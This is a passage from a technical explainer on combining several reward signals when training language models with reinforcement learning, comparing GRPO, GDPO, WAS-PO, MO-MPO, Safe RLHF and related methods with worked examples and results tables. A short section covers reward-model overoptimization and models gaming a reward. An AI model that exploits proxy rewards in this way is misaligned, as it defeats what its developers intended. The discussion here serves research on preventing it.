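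More distinct advantages are not necessarily better, because separate normalization can introduce differences the designer did not choose. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0, 0 on one check and 0, 1, 1, 0 on the other. The first three responses each pass one check, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Separate normalization gives the first response an advantage of 0.73 and the next two 0.42, because fewer responses passed the first check. This may be useful if the first check is harder and should count for more.

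### Tool calling and mathematics

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1, as in *SAW*. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and averaged each result over five training runs.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
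|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though only slightly on format for the larger model. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, so the experiment cannot show whether these gains came from preserving information, giving format more influence, or both.

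The mathematics experiments gave one reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, so the two rewards had the same scale. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
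| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. Training with the length limit lowered every model's accuracy on AIME under both methods.

The easier reward still dominated early training when each reward was normalized separately. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO. With GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew longer.

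GDPO's better control of length may come from penalizing rare violations more heavily. Suppose one response in a group of 16 is too long, half are correct, and the two rewards are uncorrelated. In the raw total, being too long lowers a response's score as much as being wrong does. Standardizing each reward separately makes the length penalty about twice as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, because the length scores vary less than the correctness scores. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

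They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it for the share of tests passed, for staying within a length limit (counted only when the program was fully correct), and for not crashing. On all four benchmarks, GDPO's pass rates were within a percentage point of GRPO's, and its programs crashed and exceeded the length limit less often.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and colleagues, 2026) independently compared GRPO and GDPO and found a smaller difference. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calling, but with different rewards and batches of only 32 responses. On prompts held out from training, GRPO scored 0.479 and GDPO 0.474 with two rewards, 0.397 and 0.446 with three, and 0.519 and 0.516 with four. GRPO's three-reward scores varied widely between runs, and the four-reward scores came from two runs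 each.

### Why the format reward failed without the division

The most surprising result in the GDPO paper's tool-calling table is the 0% correct format for GRPO without the division. An average of 0% means that every run failed on format, although the correctness reward rose about as high as it did with GDPO. Ordinary GRPO, which keeps the division, reached 76.33% correct format. The larger range of the correctness reward cannot explain this difference, because within one group correctness outweighs format equally with and without the division.

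The division does change how much one group counts compared with another. Take two groups of four responses. In the first, all four tool calls are equally wrong and only one response has the right format. In the second, all four responses have the wrong format, but two calls are completely right and two completely wrong.

| | Advantage for correct format, first group | Advantage for a correct call, second group |
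|---|---|---|
| With division | +1.73 | +1 |
| Without division | +0.75 | +3 |

With the division, the training signal for format is stronger than the signal for correctness. Without it, the format signal is a quarter as strong as the correctness signal, so the ratio between them changes about sevenfold. Removing the division weakens the format signal most in groups where correctness doesn't vary, which are the groups that give the clearest signal about format.

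An early loss might then become permanent. The untrained model used the right format in 4.74% of its responses on the benchmark. At that rate, 82% of groups of four contain no correctly formatted response and so provide no training signal about format. If the first updates make the format rarer still, there will be almost no correctly formatted responses for the reward to reinforce.

Without the division, correctness scores with a spread above 1 produce larger advantages, and the larger updates that result could themselves also be harmful. Adam probably offsets much of this increase. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), a later paper on normalizing rewards for Atari, reports that Adam seemed to cancel much of the difference in scale when an agent had a single value prediction. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training but don't identify what caused the instability. A run that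 divided the whole batch by one number, instead of dividing each group by its own spread, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Strength of preference and near-ties

Separate normalization also discards information. With two responses, an overseer's standardized scores depend only on which response it prefers. Suppose overseer A scores two responses 10 and 1, and overseer B scores them 5.0 and 5.1. The first response has a much higher raw total, 15.0 against 6.1. After separate normalization, A's large preference and B's tiny one cancel, and the policy learns nothing. When there are only two responses and the overseers are equally weighted, the method amounts to a majority vote.

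With larger groups, normalization preserves the relative gaps between responses to one prompt, but it still removes the differences between prompts. Suppose a safety overseer scores four responses to a dangerous request at 1, 4, 7 and 10, and four responses to a harmless one at 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3. After normalization, both sets become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then pushes the policy as strongly toward the slightly safer answer to the harmless request as toward the much safer answer to the dangerous one.

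Olaleye and colleagues describe GDPO as in effect multiplying overseer $k$'s nominal weight on each prompt by $1/\sigma_k(x)$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the spread of its scores on that prompt. The less an overseer's scores differ, the more each point counts, unless the scores are exactly equal, in which case the overseer has no effect. In their experiments, one reward for length ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among responses that earned it. When all four responses in a group earned it, GDPO enlarged these small differences to the same scale as those of any other reward. The effect is minor for checks that return 0 or 1, because in a group of four their spread is nearly the same whenever it isn't zero.

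The code that standardizes scores usually adds a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. A developer could set this constant much higher, to the smallest spread that ought to matter. With a constant of 0.5, the harmless request in the example would keep 18% of its full push and the dangerous one 87%. But the constant depends on the overseer's units, which the method was supposed to make irrelevant.

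If part of an overseer's small spread is noise, separate normalization enlarges that as well, while the overseer's real preferences lose influence.

Equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using two rewards, one from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and one for staying close to a reference length. Under GRPO, Qwen's average score from the reward model rose from 5.55 to 5.81, but its length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Under MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they started. The researchers argue that staying near the original model is the best outcome when two important objectives conflict. That may be true, but the scores would also barely change if the model could not improve either one by much, or if the method cancelled out the two overseers' preferences.

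### Duplicate overseers

Standardizing the scores removes the extra influence an overseer gets from a large spread, but overseers who agree with each other can still outweigh the rest. Suppose two of three overseers give identical scores and the third is independent of them. In the formula from Theorem 2, $K$ is 3 and the correlations of the ordered pairs add up to 2. The scores of each overseer in the matching pair then have a correlation of $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$ with the advantage, while the independent overseer's scores have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$.

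| Identical copies of A | A's correlation with the advantage | B's correlation with the advantage | B's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last row has the same correlations as the earlier example in which one overseer's scores had five times the spread of the other's. Five copies of an overseer therefore dominate exactly as much as one overseer with five times the spread, but separate normalization prevents only the dominance caused by spread.

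A developer is unlikely to use exact copies of an overseer but could easily use close ones. For example, they might use two reward models trained on the same comparisons, or separate scores for clarity, conciseness and readability that mostly rise and fall together.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the correlations before adding the scores. Their method, WAS-PO, standardizes each reward across the batch and keeps a running estimate of the correlation matrix $\Sigma$. It then computes

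$$A = w^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\, z,$$

where $z$ is the list of standardized scores, $w$ is the list of nominal weights, and $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the matrix that turns $z$ into uncorrelated components while changing each score as little as possible. (The researchers call this whitening, a stronger operation than the one Meta used for Llama 2.) Finally, the method standardizes the advantages across the batch, as GDPO does.

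Even in theory this helps only partly. Suppose the scores of A and a near-copy of A have a correlation of 0.9, B is independent, and all three weights are equal. Adding the standardized scores gives B an effective weight of 0.21. WAS-PO raises it to 0.33, which treats the near-copy as a separate third overseer. If the developer thinks of the pair as one overseer, B's weight should be 0.5.

Unequal weights can cause a worse problem. For two overseers with weights $a > b$ and a correlation of $\rho$, WAS-PO multiplies the standardized scores by

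$$v_A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right), \qquad v_B = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit and $v_B$ becomes negative. Squaring both fractions and comparing them shows that this happens when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. At 0.98, the multipliers are 2.94 and −2.01, so training would penalize whatever B rewards.

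This happened on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward for correct answers had a weight of 1 and the format reward a weight of 0.3. The format reward counted only when the answer was correct, so the two rewards were almost identical at first. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. As correctly formatted answers became rarer, the actual correlation between the rewards fell to about 0.41 by step 50. But the running estimate changed too slowly to drop below the threshold before about step 58, so the method kept penalizing the format after the actual correlation had fallen below the threshold.

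The tool-calling results were mixed. The training reward in the table is the weighted average over the whole run, and its maximum rises with the number of rewards. Held-out accuracy is out of 1.

| Rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
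| Four | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three and four rewards, WAS-PO earned more training reward than GDPO in all ten pairs of runs but was no more accurate on new prompts. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend it for improving held-out accuracy. They also can't tell how much of the difference comes from removing correlations between rewards, because WAS-PO also standardizes across the batch, while GDPO standardizes within each group. They tested the two changes separately only with two rewards, where a version that kept the correlations scored 0.965, slightly below WAS-PO's 0.972 on the same three seeds. The experiments used one small model, and much of the correlation came from a rule that cancelled the other rewards whenever accuracy was zero.

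They advise merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or at least not removing the correlation between them. A developer who averages A with its near-copy, standardizes the average and then adds B gives B half the effective weight without inverting a matrix.

### When the ratios should stay as they are

Whether any of these corrections is right depends on what the nominal weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if the weights apply to the raw rewards, correlation between the rewards needs no correction, and adding the rewards before normalizing is the method that respects the weights.

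Suppose a delivery robot earns money for punctuality and loses money for the electricity it uses. Across attempts at the same delivery, the standard deviation is $1.00 for the punctuality payment and $0.02 for the electricity cost. Both are measured in dollars, so their relative value is already set. Normalizing them separately would treat saving two cents of electricity as equal to earning a dollar for punctuality, overweighting electricity by a factor of 50.

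Dividing every reward component by the same number, such as the standard deviation of the total, avoids this by preserving the ratios between components. The updates stay a convenient size, and the robot still weighs electricity against punctuality as intended. GRPO's summed normalization does this within each group. Preserving ratios is a poor choice for two reward models with arbitrary units, because nobody chose the ratio between them.

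A designer can also use both methods at different levels. They could combine the payment and the electricity cost in fixed ratios, then standardize that total separately from a passenger-comfort score whose units have no agreed price.

### Group, batch and running statistics

The remaining choice is where the average and the spread come from. The table applies four options to the earlier safety scores, which were 1, 4, 7 and 10 for the dangerous request and 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 for the harmless one. Each cell gives the advantages of the worst and best responses.

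| Average | Spread | Dangerous request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Group | −1.34 and +1.34 | −1.34 and +1.34 |
| Batch | Batch | −2.14 and +1.17 | +0.43 and +0.54 |
| Group | Batch, after subtracting group averages | −1.90 and +1.90 | −0.06 and +0.06 |
| Group | Running value of 2 from earlier batches | −2.25 and +2.25 | −0.08 and +0.08 |

MO-GRPO and GDPO use group statistics, which adapt to every prompt but erase the difference between the two requests. With only a few responses per prompt, these statistics are also rough estimates.

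Normalizing with batch statistics keeps the difference but gives every response to the harmless request a positive reward, even the worst, because the request was easy. Pushing all the responses up cancels out on average, as in the earlier discussion of baselines, but it makes individual updates less reliable. The batch spread also includes differences between prompts. Suppose a readability score is near 9 for simple topics and near 3 for technical ones, but varies by only 0.2 between responses on the same topic. Its batch spread would be about 3, and dividing by that would leave the overseer with almost no influence on which response the policy learns to prefer.

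Subtracting each group's average before measuring the spread across the batch avoids both problems. It gives the overseers equal influence over the batch as a whole, while giving an overseer more influence on prompts where it has a strong opinion. An overseer that cares about only a few prompts can then have very large advantages on them.

Running statistics, as in PopArt, use much more data than one batch but adjust slowly when returns change. Hessel and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0003, so an old return loses half its weight only after about 2,300 updates of the statistics. That suited games whose scores changed over billions of frames. A language model may train for only a few hundred steps, and an outdated estimate can do harm in that time, as WAS-PO's format failure shows.

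A developer can also measure the statistics once, before training, and keep them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues did this for English–Japanese translation, using the average and spread of each reward on the 2021 competition data. The model did not learn to game readability, and it performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. This suggests that a reasonable common scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. However, fixed statistics require an extra pass through the data, and the researchers warn that training can become unstable when new texts have different score distributions.

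## Limiting influence with budgets, constraints and conditions

An objective that is easier to learn can still dominate after overseers' scores are put on a common scale, as the length reward did early in the mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues. A developer who cares more about correctness would naturally lower the weight on length.

### When a lower weight barely helps

Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and varying the weight on length. The table gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of responses that exceeded the 4,000-token limit. In the last two columns, the length reward counts only when the answer is correct.

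| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25, where it was still below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. Under GRPO, accuracy rose by about a point with each reduction in the weight.

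Liu and colleagues attribute the weak effect to brevity being easier to learn than correctness. The model can earn the length reward on every problem by writing less, but it has to work out a correct solution to each problem separately.

The price that the weights put on length may also have played a part. Suppose a short answer to some problem has a probability $p_S$ of being correct and a long answer has a probability $p_L$. With a weight of $w$ on length, the short answer earns $p_S + w$ on average and the long one earns $p_L$. A long answer is worthwhile only if

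$$p_L - p_S > w.$$

At a weight of 1 this is impossible, and at 0.5 the extra length must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. At 0.25 the required gain is 25 points, which is plausible on more problems. These figures are only a rough guide because they use the raw total without normalization.

GRPO can also cancel the weight on the length reward. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, only their length rewards differ, and after normalization a weight of 0.25 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1.

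### Rewards that count only under a condition

The conditional reward makes the easier objective depend on the harder one. If overseer A's score must reach a threshold $t$ before overseer B's score counts, B's reward becomes

$$\tilde r_B = \begin{cases} r_B & \text{if } r_A \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When length counts only for correct answers, a short answer earns $p_S(1+w)$ on average and a long one still earns $p_L$. The table compares the two kinds of reward at a weight of 1.

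| Problem | Chance correct, short / long | Ordinary reward, short / long | Conditional reward, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% / 95% | 1.90 / 0.95 | 1.80 / 0.95 |
| Hard | 10% / 30% | 1.10 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.30 |

The ordinary reward favours short answers to both problems, while the conditional reward favours a long answer to the hard one because a short wrong answer earns nothing.

The results fit this calculation. With GDPO and a weight of 1, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model scored before training, and raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point improvement is fewer than one and a half problems, but average accuracy over all five benchmarks also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4%. With GRPO, the share of overlong responses rose from 0.9% to 10.7% but average accuracy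 stayed at 68.3%, so longer answers alone were not enough to improve accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also report that changing the weight had more predictable effects once the reward was conditional. This is clearer for GRPO, where each reduction in weight produced more overlong responses on AIME. With GDPO, nearly all of the increase came when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75.

The designer of a conditional reward must choose which overseer sets the condition, where the threshold lies, and what a response earns when it falls short. The threshold is obvious when the condition is a correct mathematical answer, but not when it is a learned safety score, which was also a difficulty with Llama 2's switching rule. Giving zero to responses that fall short works only if no response that meets the condition can score lower. For example, if helpfulness scores run from −5 to 5 and count only for safe responses,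 an unsafe response gets 0 for helpfulness, more than a safe response that scored −2.

A strict condition also delays learning. If the policy almost never meets it, the dependent overseer's reward is almost always zero and barely affects the updates.

### A budget for each objective

Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace weights with limits on how far each objective can move the policy in one update. Their method, MO-MPO, has three steps:

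1. For each objective $k$, it estimates $Q_k(s,a)$, the discounted total of that objective's rewards that the policy can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$.
2. For each objective, it finds the distribution over actions, $q_k$, that has the highest expected $Q_k$ while staying within an average KL divergence of $\epsilon_k$ from the current policy.
3. It fits one new policy to all these distributions, by maximizing the sum over objectives of $\mathbb{E}_{q_k}[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$. A further limit keeps the new policy close to the current one.

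The solution to the second step has the same exponential form as the optimum under a KL penalty:

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right).$$

The temperature $\eta_k$ controls how strongly the distribution favours high-value actions. The designer does not choose it directly. MO-MPO finds the value that uses up the budget $\epsilon_k$, by minimizing

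$$g(\eta) = \eta\,\epsilon_k + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{Q_k(s,a)/\eta}\big]\Big].$$

Suppose a policy gives each of two responses half the time. Overseer A prefers response 1 by one point, and overseer B prefers response 2 by ten. With a budget of 0.02 each, A's distribution gives response 1 a probability of 60%, and B's gives it 40%. If the limit on the total change does not interfere, the fitted policy is the average of the two distributions, so response 1 stays at 50%. Summing the raw rewards would have favoured response 2 by nine points. If the designer cuts B's budget to 0.005, B's distribution gives response 1 a probability of 45%, and the fitted policy gives it 52.5%.

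Multiplying an objective's rewards by 10 multiplies $Q_k$ by 10. The new function to minimize, evaluated at $10\eta$, is

$$10\eta\,\epsilon_k + 10\eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[e^{10\,Q_k/(10\eta)}\big]\Big] = 10\, g(\eta),$$

so its minimum lies at a temperature ten times as high as before. The ratio $Q_k/\eta_k$ is unchanged, and so is the distribution $q_k$.

For small budgets, expanding the exponential shows how MO-MPO relates to separate normalization:

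$$\frac{q_k(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \approx 1 + \sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\;\frac{Q_k(s,a) - \bar Q_k(s)}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here $\bar Q_k(s)$ is the average value in that situation, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread around those averages over all situations. MO-MPO therefore acts much like standardizing each objective and giving it a weight of $\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}$. A designer has to quadruple an objective's budget to double its influence. Because $\sigma_k$ covers all situations, an objective still has more influence in situations where its values differ more between actions.

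Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MO-MPO on the three-action task where a 20-fold increase in one objective's rewards had overridden the weights. They gave both objectives a budget of 0.01 for equal preference; to favour either one, they gave it 0.01 and the other 0.002. In all three cases, MO-MPO learned the same policy with or without the increase.

The humanoid experiment was a harder test. The researchers trained many policies with different weights or budgets and measured the hypervolume, which grows as the policies offer better combinations of speed and energy use. With the original energy penalty, MO-MPO reached 5.9 million and weighted sums 5.0 million. With a penalty ten times as large, the figures were 69 million and 26 million. (The larger penalty changes the units, so only figures for the same penalty are comparable.)

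When a real robot arm was trained to insert a peg into a hole, policies trained with weighted sums at first learned either to complete the task or to limit the force on the wrist, but not both. The MO-MPO policy improved at both from the start, though the researchers trained only one policy for each setting. Budgets offered no clear benefit where the objectives mostly agreed. On one such task, imitating recorded human movement, MO-MPO achieved a slightly lower hypervolume than weighted sums.

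The designer must still choose the budgets. MO-MPO measures each one from the current policy, so an objective can still move the policy a long way over many updates. Even an objective with very weak preferences uses its whole budget, because the temperature falls until it does. As with separate normalization, this can amplify noise, and two copies of an overseer would get two budgets.

### Constraints with a Lagrange multiplier

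Some objectives only need to reach an acceptable level. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harmfulness below a limit.

Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% in other annotations that recorded a single overall preference.

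The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The safety data trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

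The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so that zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. On test data, the sign of the cost matched the safety label 95.6% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

Ideally every response would have a cost below zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, Dai and colleagues constrain the average instead:

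$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward and $d$ adjusts how strict the limit is. The Lagrangian method turns this into a weighted sum with a changing weight:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$. In its simplest form, with a step size of $\alpha$, the multiplier's update is

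$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha J_C\big).$$

While responses are too harmful on average, $\lambda$ rises and safety gets more weight. Once average harm is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness regains influence.

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale. In each round, the researchers collected new annotations and retrained the reward and cost models, and from the second round on they added new adversarial prompts, so the constraint alone cannot account for these gains.

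A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the constrained method. The researchers subtracted the cost from the reward using seven different weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the constrained method, which may be because the best weight changes during training.

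The limit on the average cost still allows some very harmful responses, because a policy could offset a dangerous answer with many cautious ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 18 average zero.

### Rescaling a cost

A multiplier adapts to the scale of the cost. At a solution where the constraint is active, the two gradients balance:

$$\nabla J_R = \lambda\, \nabla J_C.$$

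If every cost and its threshold become ten times as large, the same policy satisfies this equation with a multiplier one tenth the size. The product of multiplier and cost is unchanged, so the cost has the same influence on the policy.

That holds only at the solution. Before training reaches it, multiplying the cost by ten makes $\lambda$ rise ten times as fast, and each unit of $\lambda$ has ten times the effect. Unless the developer reduces the multiplier's step size, the influence of safety therefore changes 100 times as fast, and training may swing between overly cautious and overly permissive policies.

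The threshold must also keep the same meaning when the cost model is retrained. Suppose $d$ is 1, so the average cost must be at most −1. If the retrained model gives scores twice as large, responses that averaged −0.5 on the old scale now meet the limit. With a threshold of exactly zero, rescaling the costs doesn't change the solution, but adding a constant to them still changes what the limit allows, as it does with the threshold in Llama 2's rule. The reverse is true of a weighted sum, where added constants cancel but multipliers affect the result.

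For the same reason, a developer should not standardize costs before comparing them with the threshold. Standardized costs always average zero, however harmful the responses are. A check that returns 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones has a more useful scale, because a threshold of 0.02 means that at most 2% of responses may be unsafe.

### Stopping before a reward model becomes misleading

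Constraints can also stop training from raising an overseer's score too far. A reward model only approximates what people want, and past some point a higher score goes with worse responses. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards: METEOR, which measures similarity to a reference reply, and a measure of whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose to a peak and then fell as the reward increased. They then fitted a surface to the results from all the runs and found that the best pair of reward scores differed from the scores at the two separate peaks.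 They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards. A threshold measured for one overseer may therefore be wrong once a developer adds another.

In the constrained versions, each reward has its own multiplier. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each score to reach at least its proxy point. When a score passes that point, its multiplier falls toward zero and the reward loses its influence, even if its scores vary widely. The other reward can still push that score higher if the two are correlated. Another version requires each score to equal its proxy point. Its multipliers can become negative, so training lowers a score that has risen above its proxy point.

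Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints kept the reward models within their useful range and improved the evaluation score. Finding the thresholds requires a trusted measure of quality, and using separate runs to find them takes a lot of compute. The researchers also developed a version that searches for the thresholds during a single run. If a developer retrains one of the reward models, the old thresholds may no longer apply.

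### Flattening high scores

A simpler way to stop an overseer from earning ever more influence with very high scores is to transform its scores before adding them. One suitable function is

$$f(r) = \ln \sigma(r - r_0),$$

where $r_0$ is the score that the designer considers good enough. Far above $r_0$, another point adds almost nothing. Far below it, a point is still worth nearly a point. The table uses an $r_0$ of zero for both overseers.

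| Response | A | B | Raw sum | A, transformed | B, transformed | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 6 | 0.00 | −2.13 | −2.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.44 |

A's enthusiasm for response 1 no longer makes up for B's low score, because 2 was already good enough for A.

This transformation limits how much an overseer's high scores can raise a response's reward, but not how much its low scores can lower it. If B's scores became ten times larger, response 1 would lose about 20 points instead of 2. That may be acceptable for a safety overseer, but the designer must still choose a sensible scale as well as $r_0$.

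Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a length reward with a similar shape. In one experiment, responses of up to 1,024 tokens earned 1, those of 2,048 or more earned 0, and the reward between them was

$$1 - \left(\frac{\text{length} - 1024}{1024}\right)^2.$$

Shortening a response by 256 tokens raises the reward by 0.44 if the response starts at 2,048 tokens, but by only 0.06 if it starts at 1,280.

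Normalizing each reward separately can undo this flattening. If the responses in a group run from 1,030 to 1,130 tokens, their length rewards differ by only about 0.01, but standardizing within the group enlarges those differences by rescaling the rewards to a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the spread across the whole batch would preserve more of the flattening.

### Weights that change during training

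Some methods reduce an overseer's weight automatically as the policy masters its objective. *SAW*, by He and colleagues, sets each weight from the coefficient of variation of an overseer's scores across the batch:

$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}.$$

The weights can multiply either the raw rewards, before GRPO normalizes their total, or the rewards that GDPO has already normalized separately. The table gives accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark and a combined score for the quality and conciseness of Reddit post summaries.

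| Task | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B model | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3B model | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| Summaries (out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

All six comparisons favour SAW, but most of the differences are small, and the summary scores came from the same AI judge that supplied the rewards during training. SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step. A method that sets weights by comparing the overseers' gradients added between 159% and 189% and usually did slightly worse.

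SAW's weights do not depend on the units of the rewards, but an overseer's influence still can. If one overseer's scores become ten times larger, its coefficient of variation and weight stay the same, so it contributes ten times as much when SAW multiplies raw rewards in GRPO. The designer therefore has to give the rewards comparable scales or use SAW with separate normalization.

The coefficient of variation also depends on the zero point. When rewards can be negative, SAW subtracts the lowest possible score from them to keep the mean positive. Suppose correctness scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the lowest possible score is −3, the coefficient is 0.5/5, or 0.10. If the designer sets the minimum at −10 to be cautious, the coefficient falls to 0.5/12, or about 0.04. He et al. acknowledge this sensitivity to shifts. They tested only pairs of rewards.

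Wang and colleagues measure progress more directly. Their method, SA-MRPO, standardizes each reward separately and multiplies the designer's weight $w_k$ by a factor that shrinks as the average reward nears its maximum:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\text{batch average} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}.$$

When $\gamma = 0$, the method is the same as GDPO. If the average reward is 0.95 for length and 0.5 for correctness, both out of 1, correctness has 5.6 times the weight of length at $\gamma = 0.75$ and 10 times at $\gamma = 1$.

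This can reverse the direction in which training pushes a response. Suppose a response is one standard deviation better than its group on length, where the average reward is 0.9, and half a standard deviation worse on correctness, where the average is 0.5. GDPO with equal weights gives it a positive advantage. SA-MRPO gives it a negative one when

$$\gamma > \frac{\ln(1/0.5)}{\ln(0.5/0.1)} \approx 0.43.$$

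Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, using correctness and length rewards. The table gives average rewards on their evaluation set, then accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and average response length.

| Training | Correctness reward | Length reward | Benchmark accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 | 47.8% | 2,212 |
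| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.533 | 0.923 | 49.9% | 856 |

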